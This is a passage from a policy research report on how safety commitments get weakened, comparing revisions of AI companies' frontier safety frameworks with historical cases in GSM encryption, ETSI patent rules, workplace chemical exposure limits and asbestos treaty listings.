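*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by late 2025 and lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight without one. The difference is probably IBM and Samsung, which signed the pledge but appear on neither of the first paper's lists. Some of these companies may not build models advanced enough to fall under the pledge, but the promise to publish a framework did not exempt them.

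Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it fully meets. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice of every company would have scored 54%.

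The criteria demand more than the Seoul pledge does, so these scores are not compliance rates, though the two overlap on some points. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure to decide whether a model may proceed, which the pledge requires. But all 12 scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, so it is hard to assess whether a company has exceeded its own limit. Stelling and her co-authors did the study at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They also scored only the companies' documents, which may differ from their conduct. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on such tests.

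*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a different set of pledges, made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The six highest-scoring companies each reached at least 66%, and all were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Companies that had signed early generally scored higher. The two studies used different criteria, so the higher scores do not show that companies kept their White House pledges better than their Seoul ones.

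Public documents can support only limited conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They propose independent audits at four levels of assurance, but consider only the lower two feasible today.

### How the frameworks changed

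The table compares versions of four companies' frameworks from different dates. Stelling and colleagues quote the wording from xAI and Google DeepMind, and Fortune (2025) reported the change at OpenAI. The last row compares the 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Company and dates | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
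| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | the safety case "will be updated" | it "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, same versions | AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| OpenAI, first version to April 2025 | no release of a model above "medium risk" | might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one |
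| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | "we will pause training until" a security standard is in place | if in the lead, will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

The timing at xAI is the most suspicious. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework in August dropped the thresholds, along with a commitment to have outside experts test the company's safeguards. The company may have decided that its draft numbers were poor, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording, and the Seoul pledge requires one. This timing is more likely if the company wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing the thresholds, so the case comes close to meeting all four conditions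 for strategic dilution. Internal documents could show whether the new model prompted the deletion.

Google DeepMind loosened some of its commitments and tightened others. In September 2025 it replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function" and began to allow comparisons with competitors' models in its release decisions. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the most critical threats, but removing the figure "2x" from one of its thresholds made that threshold less precise. The update also described the company's risk assessments in more detail. The next version, from April 2026, was stricter. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it added lower capability levels that trigger assessment and safeguards earlier, and it raised the security standard for models that people could misuse.

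OpenAI's revision was mixed as well. Part of the change in the table may reflect a different definition, since a model that is "high risk" before safeguards may be "medium risk" after them, but the exception for rivals does loosen the framework. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. A blog post by thezvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disputes this by quoting the old top threshold, which covered content that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the update brought "stronger requirements" for reducing risks. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but too vague about safeguards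 to be "much of a commitment".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave the fullest reasons for weakening a promise. Under its old policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the new policy, it promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It does not promise to wait if a competitor without such measures is close behind.

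The exception for rivals had grown over time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund trace it from the first version in 2023, which mentioned only an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic instead starts from a lower level of protection and promises more only if it leads or others do the same. It also moved protection against theft of its models by hostile states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

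Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

The timing allows a less generous reading. One of Anthropic's old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed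 case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. However, it had just published a sabotage risk report for the February model, although its policy did not yet require one.

The new policy weakened Anthropic's obligations but added stronger checks. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If its case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and an outside trust must approve the report. An update in April 2026 let the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

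Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more positively. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

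Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because it did not expect to meet some of its obligations alone. The company deliberately reduced an obligation before it came due, which is strategic dilution in the literal sense. Concern for safety and concern for market share would each have led to this change, so one cannot tell from the text which mattered more. Anthropic did, however, follow the Seoul rule on publishing reasons.

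### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, companies made a new pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which covered different subjects from the earlier ones. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms as signatories. According to Fortune (2026), they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen testing of their models across languages and cultures. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies may choose their own tools and evaluation methods.

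Fortune calls both pledges "safety commitments", but neither concerns thresholds or the release of dangerous models. Testing in more languages can still improve safety if a model's safeguards work less well outside English. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the language pledge as the first of its kind and attributes it to years of research and advocacy.

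All five global companies that signed the New Delhi pledge had also signed the Seoul pledge. The New Delhi pledge did not amend the earlier one, so it did not weaken any commitments, but it shifted attention away from severe risks, much as the governments' declaration did.

### From pledges to law

Some of the Seoul promises have since become legal duties, which is good evidence that the commitments have not steadily weakened. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

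Stelling and colleagues describe how two of these laws work. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

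The promises to write a framework and follow it became legal duties under these laws. The laws can also apply to companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. For example, if Mistral builds a model that poses systemic risks, it has duties under EU law whether or not it keeps its pledge.

But companies still choose their own thresholds, and SB 53 does not turn the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks can't be contained into a general ban. Its fines depend on what the company has written in its framework. A developer that stays silent after writing that it "will" notify the police can be in violation, but probably not if it wrote that it "may" notify them. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law could therefore encourage companies to promise less.

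The EU code may have widened the range of risks that companies cover. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion risk that the company had stopped tracking a year earlier. OpenAI says that its older, voluntary framework still contains practices that go beyond the law, but it can withdraw those as freely as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

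## Telecommunications standards: encryption and patent rules

In most of the AI cases, either the stronger draft is missing or nobody has said who objected to it. Two disputes from the early years of digital mobile phones are better documented. In one, engineers later described how governments had pressed for weaker encryption. In the other, the record includes the stricter patent rule, the protests against it and the milder rule that replaced it.

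### The key length of GSM phones

GSM is a digital mobile phone system that European countries developed in the 1980s and that later spread to much of the world. Its designers worked first under an association of national telephone administrations, then from 1989 under the new European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). They had to decide how to encrypt calls between a phone and the nearest base station. Encryption scrambles a call using a secret number, or key. An eavesdropper can try one key after another until the call makes sense, so a longer key gives more protection.

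*We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's* (Færaas, 2014), published in the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, reports the recollections of four men involved in the work on GSM. According to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014), the engineers originally wanted a 128-bit key. Jan Arild Audestad of the Norwegian operator Telenor said that the British asked for 48 bits, and that the West Germans objected because they feared East German spying. In Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*, Audestad describes the compromise as a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero, which left 54 bits for an eavesdropper to guess.

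Each bit is either 0 or 1, so removing one halves the number of possible keys. The table assumes an eavesdropper who can test a billion keys per second.

| Key length | Status | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | British proposal | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 3 days |
| 54 bits | effective length adopted | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 7 months |
| 64 bits | length on paper | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |
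| 128 bits | engineers' proposal | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

The ten zeros alone made the search 1,024 times shorter. Going from 128 bits to 54 made it 2⁷⁴ (about 19 billion trillion) times shorter.

Key length sets only the upper limit on an eavesdropper's work, because a badly designed cipher can have shortcuts. Anderson (1994), in *A5 (Was: HACKING DIGITAL PHONES)*, a post to an internet discussion group, described a shortcut that needed only 2⁴⁰ trials. At the speeds he estimated, a few dozen programmable chips would have finished within hours. Audestad maintains that 128-bit encryption would have been uncrackable even in 2014, but achieving that would also have required a better cipher.

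### Where the accounts conflict

The sources disagree about the final key length. Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot (2015), in *Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security*, give it as 56 bits, which would take four times as long to search as 54. They cite the Aftenposten report for this part, so the difference is probably a mistake rather than separate evidence.

It is also unclear how isolated Britain's opponents were. Audestad names Britain as the country that wanted a short key, and The Local adds "possibly other countries". Anderson had heard of a "terrific row" in the mid-1980s between the signals intelligence agencies of NATO countries, in which the Germans wanted strong encryption and the others did not. He also wrote that the final cipher was a French design. His account is second-hand and does not single out Britain, but he wrote it 20 years before the Aftenposten interviews, so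 it is independent evidence that the dispute took place and that the Germans wanted strong encryption. World-Text's *GSM. Insecure by Political Design* quotes another participant, Peter van der Arend, who recalled arguing against stopping at 54 bits and said he "eventually lost support from the others".

The evidence on motive is weaker. Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate had told him that Britain's secret services wanted to "eavesdrop more easily". This is hearsay, although from a member of the delegation. The blog post *How GCHQ kept the world's cellphones insecure* (2014) infers that the target was Asia. *Computing* mentions a possible commercial reason, since phones with 128-bit encryption could not have been sold in communist Eastern Europe.

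Export limits are a reasonable rival explanation, but they do not explain why callers in Western Europe also needed a short key. In 1989 the designers added a second, much weaker cipher for markets outside Europe, and they could have kept a long key for Western Europe in the same way. The GSM case therefore probably meets all four conditions for strategic dilution, since participants remember a stronger proposal, a weaker result, the country that asked for the change and the reason its delegate gave. British government papers from the time would make this finding much firmer.

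The choice was hard to undo because, as Jøsang and colleagues explain, the ciphers are built into the hardware of phones and base stations. They add that a fake base station can make a modern phone fall back to the old system. The original GSM encryption was still in use after nearly 25 years, whereas the industry replaced Wi-Fi's first security method, which also proved weak, after about five.

### ETSI's patent rule of 1993

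Technical standards often rely on patented inventions. A patent is *essential* to a standard if nobody can make compliant equipment without using it. Its owner could block competitors or charge them a very high price, because they can no longer switch to another technology. Standards bodies try to prevent this by asking owners to promise licences on *fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory* (FRAND) terms, which broadly means that anyone who needs a licence should be able to get one at a reasonable price, and that the owner should not favour some users over others. Pocknell and Djavaherian's *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy* traces the idea to American court cases of the 1940s and 1950s, in which companies had used patents to stifle competition and judges ordered them to license those patents to all applicants.

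GSM made the problem urgent. According to *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* (Iversen, 2001), Europe's network operators agreed in 1987 to buy equipment only from firms that would license their essential patents free of charge within Europe. Motorola, which claimed to own between two dozen and 30 such patents, refused. The operators feared Motorola could hold up the whole system.

ETSI then tried to write a general rule. A draft, *Intellectual Property Policy and Procedures* (1991), later became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit between Apple and Samsung. It required members to license their essential patents to one another by default. A member could withhold a patent only "in exceptional cases", and only if it told ETSI within 90 days of the approval of the first work programme for the standard.

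Tech Monitor reported in 1993 that ETSI had extended the notice period to 180 days, but that members who refused to sign faced expulsion or demotion to observer. Mossoff (2023) lists other terms in *Patent Injunctions and the FRAND Commitment*. Patent owners had to commit to a maximum royalty in advance, let each licensee claim any clearly better terms that another had received, and give up injunctions (court orders to stop using a patent).

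The strict rule's backers also had a financial interest in it. *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy* (Schindler, 2024) summarises the recollections of Ruud Peters, who sat on ETSI's patent committee and later became head of intellectual property at Philips. Peters says the rule came mainly from network operators, who wanted to pay less for patents. Philips opposed the rule, and Schindler writes for a patent-licensing firm, so this account is partisan. But it fits the operators' earlier demand for free licences.

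### Why ETSI gave way

IBM, AT&T, Philips, Apple and Motorola objected. Mossoff reports that ETSI received 12 to 14 letters from members threatening to leave. The American computer industry's trade association, CBEMA, complained to the European Commission that the rule broke competition law. President Clinton and other American officials raised the matter with European governments, and the US Justice Department joined the dispute in March 1994.

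The patent holders argued that joining ETSI would make them lose control of their most valuable inventions. A competitor could propose a standard based on another member's technology, and that member would have to license it if it missed the 180-day deadline, even if it had taken no part in the work. IBM said that 180 days was too short to discover which of its patents a future standard might need. ETSI's deputy director, Frede Ask, replied that without early notice a working group could work on a standard for years and then have to redesign it around a withheld patent.

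The complaint about time had some merit. In ETSI's *Final Texts from 3rd Plenary meeting* (1994), a special committee set up to settle the dispute agreed that members needed a "complete and stable draft" of a standard before they could identify the relevant patents. But pressure seems to have mattered more than persuasion. ETSI had claimed 88% support in its assembly for the 1993 measures, yet in a ballot the next summer, 88% of members voted to drop the undertaking. Sources close to ETSI told Tech Monitor that most did so because the market was reluctant to consider ETSI's standards while the dispute continued.

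The assembly adopted a milder policy on 23 November 1994, according to ETSI (1996).

| Subject | 1993 rule | 1994 policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to license | applies unless the member gives notice in time | ETSI asks the owner for a promise, which the owner may refuse | obligation −1 |
| Licence terms | maximum royalty stated in advance, best terms available to all | "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", without a definition | precision −1 |
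| Injunctions | the owner gives them up | no mention | coverage −1 |
| Disputes | binding arbitration | no such requirement | delegation −1 |
| Time to respond | 180 days from the start of work | three months from ETSI's request | deadline −1, since the request can come much later |

If an owner refuses to license a patent, ETSI can look for a way to write the standard without it. Once an owner has promised to license, it cannot withdraw the promise.

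This is the best-documented case of strategic dilution so far. ETSI had formally approved the stronger text, and named companies opposed it to avoid its obligations. Their reasons were partly sound, and the Commission also had doubts. In 1992 it had said it preferred "tried and proven principles", meaning the voluntary promises that other standards bodies used. Strategic dilution therefore need not harm the public, since here sellers of technology weakened a rule that buyers had written largely for their own benefit.

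ETSI never applied the 1993 rule, so it remains uncertain whether it would have driven the patent holders out. Motorola's earlier refusal made the threat to leave believable. A firm that left would also have owed ETSI no licences under the rule, so enforcing it could have increased the danger of blocked standards. But ETSI was writing the standards for a large new market, and companies that left would have lost their influence over them, so a few might have signed in the end. The operators' worst fear did not come true under the milder policy. Iversen finds that royalties did not become prohibitive and that GSM spread to many countries.

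### What "fair" and "reasonable" left open

The compromise later led to lawsuits. Pocknell and Djavaherian, who favour the companies that pay for licences, blame much of the conflict on the policy's brevity. They cite an estimate that patents under ETSI's policy account for about 75% of all lawsuits over standard-essential patents. That share is weak evidence that the wording is to blame, because a study that Mossoff cites found that more than 70% of all such patents worldwide were declared at ETSI. The content of the disputes is better evidence of the wording's effect.

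One dispute is over whether a percentage royalty should apply to the price of the chip or of the whole device. For a hypothetical $20 chip in a $600 phone, a 1% royalty would be 20 cents on the chip or $6 on the phone. Some members proposed in 2012 that ETSI base royalties on the chip, but ETSI left its policy unchanged. In a case between HTC and Ericsson, American courts accepted an offer of $2.50 per 4G device, or 1% of the device's price with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $4.

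Another dispute is over who can demand a licence. Karl Heinz Rosenbrock, ETSI's director when it wrote the policy, says that chip makers can. Peters says that members had only finished devices in mind. Both men took part in the negotiations, and both cite the same short text to support their views.

Mossoff, who sides with patent holders, argues that because ETSI considered a ban on injunctions and removed it, owners must have kept the right to seek them. European courts have granted such injunctions, including one in The Hague in 2019 against the computer maker Asus. When negotiators delete a safeguard to end a dispute, they may therefore leave the text weaker than if nobody had proposed it.

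### What carries over to AI

The GSM key length shows that a technical number can contain a political decision. Cutting it from 128 bits to 54 changed no verbs in the text, and the nominal length of 64 bits concealed part of the cut. AI standards will contain similar numbers. Suppose a standard requires testers to try to get past a model's safeguards, and each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of success. Ten attempts would find the weakness only 2% of the time, while 1,000 would find it 86% of the time. A committee could reduce the number of attempts in an annex, and few people outside the committee would notice. Comparing drafts therefore requires someone who can work out the effect of such numbers.

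Security agencies may also take an interest in AI standards without being listed as participants. In the GSM talks, Haug learned of the secret services' wishes only because a delegate told him. The United States Studies Centre recommends closer contact between national standards bodies and security officials, and clearer instructions to experts on what they may discuss about technologies with military uses. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they would make it harder to tell whether a technical objection came from an engineer or an intelligence service. Security interests do not always favour weak standards, as the West German position on GSM shows.

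Countries have already threatened to leave AI negotiations. The United States and its allies, for example, threatened not to sign the Council of Europe's convention. But leaving has different consequences in AI safety, because safety practices mostly do not have to be compatible with each other the way phones do. A phone maker that ignored GSM could not connect its phones to the network. An AI developer that ignores a safety standard still has a working product, so it gives up less by leaving. It also has less power to stop other developers from adopting the standard. The owner of an essential patent could block a telecommunications standard for everyone, but no AI developer can prevent its rivals from testing their models more strictly.

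Weak standards also have different effects in the two fields. A phone maker could not adopt a 128-bit key on its own, because the base station had to use the same cipher, so the GSM compromise limited even the companies that wanted stronger encryption. A weak AI safety standard normally sets only a minimum, which careful developers can exceed. The telecommunications comparison fits better where AI systems must share a technical format, such as marks that let one company's software recognise content made by another's.

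## Chemical safety: exposure limits, industry codes and treaty listings

Like the GSM key length, limits on workers' exposure to chemicals are political choices expressed as technical numbers. Critics have used a committee's minutes and letters to trace how some of these limits were set. The chemical industry also has a long-running voluntary code, and one of the treaties on its products lets a single country block a decision.

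### Workplace exposure limits

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is, despite its name, a private association of workplace health specialists. Since the 1940s it has published *threshold limit values*, the concentrations of chemicals in air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. The limits are voluntary, but the US workplace regulator, OSHA, made almost all of the 1968 list legally enforceable in the early 1970s, and many other countries based their own limits on ACGIH's.

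Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, examined the reasons that ACGIH had published for each limit in its 1986 edition. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for the limits on 89 substances and the only basis for those on another 15. These 104 substances made up more than one in six of the fewer than 600 on ACGIH's list. They acknowledge that other experts might have identified a slightly different set.

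In 1985 the New Jersey Department of Health had asked ACGIH and the companies for the original documents on 67 substances. The two consultants used the replies and searched old committee files, but found far less than half of the unpublished material. Herbert Stokinger, the committee's former chairman, said some of this material had only come by telephone. For zinc stearate dust, ACGIH cited observations in the rubber industry that workers had inhaled it for many years without harm. B.F. Goodrich, the source of that statement, had thrown away the correspondence and said there had been no organised study.

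During the 1970s, employees of Dow and DuPont also drafted the justifications for exposure limits on their employers' products. In a later article, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) counted more than 40 Dow products assigned to one Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson. The full committee had to approve each limit, but its members were unpaid and could have 20 to 30 substances to consider at one meeting.

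The committee had a legitimate reason to rely on industry, which held most of the data, though Stokinger complained in 1969 that companies shared far too little of it. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, gave more reason for suspicion in a letter he wrote when he retired from the committee in 1975. He said that industry representatives often recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". Elkins thought many of the recommended limits were too high, although a careful company might also hold itself to a stricter level than it thinks the law should require.

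#### Vinyl chloride

The best-documented case is vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The exposure limit in the 1950s was 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1959 a Dow toxicologist, V.K. Rowe, wrote to his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that regular exposure at this level would produce "rather appreciable injury". *Vinyl Chloride*, a case study of how the industry handled its data, reports that Rowe asked his counterpart to keep this opinion confidential. Two years later Torkelson, Rowe and a colleague published animal tests and recommended a limit of 50 ppm.

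ACGIH's committee proposed adopting that figure, on the advice of a scientist at the oil company Esso. In early 1966 Stokinger met some 50 company representatives, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low. The committee then postponed the change, at Torkelson's suggestion, to wait for more experience. In 1971 it settled on 200 ppm. Three years later it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and OSHA set a legal limit of 1 ppm. The industry met that limit and soon began growing again.

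This probably meets all four conditions for strategic dilution. The committee had formally proposed 50 ppm, the result was weaker, and Torkelson, a Dow employee, had asked for the delay. Cost explains his request better than scientific doubt does, since his own published research supported the lower figure. Dow says it adopted 50 ppm as an internal limit in 1961, but Castleman and Ziem report that it knowingly exceeded that limit. A company document giving the reason for Torkelson's request would settle the matter. The Esso scientist's advice shows that people from industry did not always push for weaker limits.

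In another case, the committee announced in January 1968 that it was considering lower limits for two lead compounds used in petrol. On 1 April a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed above the existing limits had almost normal amounts of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised both limits. Only months earlier, Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's foremost medical expert, had urged Stokinger in a confidential letter to drop the existing limits because he would not risk exposing workers to such levels.

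#### Did the limits follow health or existing practice?

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against the human studies that ACGIH itself had cited. They looked for studies that reported both how much of a substance people had breathed and how many it had affected.

| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people with usable data | 158 | 72 |
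| Substances covered | 70 | 29 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| *r*² between exposure (as a multiple of the limit) and the share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| *r*² between the limits and the exposures measured in the studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

*r*² runs from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). If the limits marked the point where harm begins, many more people should have been affected above them than below. The 1976 data showed no such pattern. The limits were much closer to the exposures that researchers had found in workplaces and experiments.

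That last correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Factories tend to control very poisonous substances more tightly than mild ones, so even limits based purely on health would partly match existing exposures. The groups were also small, typically about ten people, and many of the effects were only irritation of the eyes or nose.

The original studies are more damaging to ACGIH. Roach and Rappaport reread them for 28 substances and found that for 21, researchers had already reported adverse effects below the limit. For example, ACGIH had set its limit for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but the study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed below that limit.

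Roach and Rappaport concluded that ACGIH's exposure limits were a compromise between health and what industry could achieve. A committee may reasonably consider cost, and ACGIH's had openly done so in the 1940s, but it defined the limits as protecting nearly all workers. The study shows that many limits were weak, but it does not show that anyone weakened them, because for most substances there is no stricter draft to compare with the adopted limit.

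#### ACGIH's reply and its later rules

Stokinger replied that no serious health effects had occurred in more than 40 years where employers kept exposures within the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why the limits for benzene and vinyl chloride had then fallen so far. Another defender, Dennis Paustenbach, argued in a 1990 editorial that the early committee had invited criticism and that its members would now count as "zealots" for worker protection. Hamilton (1996) quotes the passage in *ACGIH*, a post to an internet discussion group.

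Industry influence may have slowed ACGIH's committee, but ACGIH still acted on exposure limits more often than the government did. Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, an environmental newsletter, reports that ACGIH tightened 234 limits over about 20 years, while OSHA adopted only 12 new ones.

The next edition of ACGIH's justifications no longer cited the unpublished company data. But according to Castleman and Ziem, ACGIH had not reviewed most of the limits, so the new edition hid the companies' influence instead of removing it. They also rejected Rappaport's claim, in *Threshold limit values, permissible exposure limits, and feasibility* (1993), that ACGIH now had formal procedures against conflicts of interest. They wrote that members did not at that time have to disclose their consulting income even to ACGIH.

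ACGIH later made its rules much stricter. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000) requires written disclosure, although ACGIH keeps the forms confidential. Under the *Operations Manual Threshold Limit Values (TLV®) for Chemical Substances Committee* (2020), someone who works for a major producer of a chemical may discuss the science but may not draft the justification, debate the recommended limit or vote on it. Most members must come from universities or government. A proposed limit stays open for at least a year before adoption. The committee may still use unpublished company data, but some form of peer review should come first.

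These rules would have kept Torkelson from handling vinyl chloride. They would also make a similar case harder to discover, because the authors' names are confidential, the meetings are closed and the minutes usually don't record who said what. Castleman and Ziem could identify the Dow and DuPont authors only because government employees on the committee had kept its papers.

### Responsible Care

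Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental code. Canadian companies started it in 1985. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership a few years later, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. In its first decade, the American programme did not require outside audits, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring the code.

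King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 American plants belonging to some 1,500 firms. Plants had to report their toxic emissions to a public government register. King and Lenox weighted each emission by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

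Members did not improve faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. Emissions fell across the industry, so a member could truthfully report progress that had nothing to do with the code. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox's explanation is that a poor performer can benefit from the code's reputation without following it if nobody checks.

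Responsible Care's requirements stayed the same throughout, but without checks or penalties the code did not lead members to cut emissions faster than their competitors.

Later research is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study of accidents up to 2005, they found that membership made accidents about 69% less likely. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

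The American association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s. Both studies appeared after that change, but their data end before it could have had much effect, so they provide little evidence on whether the auditors made the code work better.

### Chrysotile and the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty with more than 160 parties, covers trade in hazardous chemicals but does not ban them. Once the parties list a chemical, exporters have to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it. An expert committee recommends chemicals for listing, but Article 22 requires the parties to approve each one by consensus, so a single party's objection is enough to block a listing.

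Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer and is the only form of asbestos still in wide commercial use. The treaty already lists the other forms. The expert committee found that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, and the proposal to list it has come before every conference since 2006. Each time, a few countries, most of them producers or large users, have blocked it. Canada objected in 2011, and opponents since then have included Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India and Zimbabwe. At the latest conference, in Geneva in 2025, the parties listed the pesticide carbosulfan and some products containing another, fenthion, but again failed to agree on chrysotile. Proposals to allow a vote have also failed.

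Canada's conduct is the clearest sign of motive. It exported nearly all the chrysotile it mined, and it argued that people could use the material safely under controlled conditions. That argument was a poor reason to oppose a listing, because a listing would have given importers the information they needed to control the material. In September 2012 Canada announced that it would stop objecting, after Quebec's incoming government had promised to cancel a loan for reopening one of the last mines. The medical evidence had not suddenly changed. Canada's earlier objection meets the conditions for strategic dilution because an expert body had recommended the listing, Canada openly blocked it, and Canada's position changed with its industry's prospects.

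The Stockholm Convention, which restricts or bans long-lasting pollutants, requires much more of its parties, but its listings are harder to block. If the parties cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can add a chemical. They first used this rule in 2015, when India objected to listing the wood preservative pentachlorophenol and lost by 94 votes to 2. The vote kept India from blocking the listing for other countries, but it did not force India to comply, because parties can opt out of a new listing, and for some, including India, it takes effect only if they ratify it. The listing was still a compromise, since it exempted treated utility poles.

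### What the chemical cases predict for AI

Unlike in the Rotterdam case, a single country with a large industry has mostly not blocked international AI texts so far. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, and 58 other countries issued it anyway. The United States had no vote in the Council of Europe's negotiations, but the members moved the treaty towards its position because they wanted its signature. A government that is home to most of the leading developers has influence over AI texts, even without a formal veto, because others want it to join. A veto may matter more in bodies that decide by consensus, such as the OECD, but the records that could show this are not public.

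If AI codes work as Responsible Care did, companies that join an unchecked code will be no safer than those that stay out. The G7's reporting framework and most company pledges resemble the early Responsible Care code, since few outsiders verify what the companies say. But nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's test for AI, because no public register of AI harms covers both members and non-members. Studies of the pledges mostly score what companies publish rather than the harm they cause. The accident study suggests that AI companies will be better at protecting their model weights, whose theft would hurt them directly, than at preventing harm to others.

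Of the predictions from chemical safety, the AI record best supports the one drawn from exposure limits, that rules based on companies' own evidence will drift towards what companies already do. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation decides for itself which risks are acceptable. Developers choose the danger thresholds in their safety frameworks and run most of the tests of whether their models exceed them. xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds in the company's draft framework, and the final framework left those thresholds out. The AI record has no document like Rowe's 1959 letter, in which a company's expert privately called a limit unsafe while it was still in force.

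## Emission limits: cars, ships and aircraft

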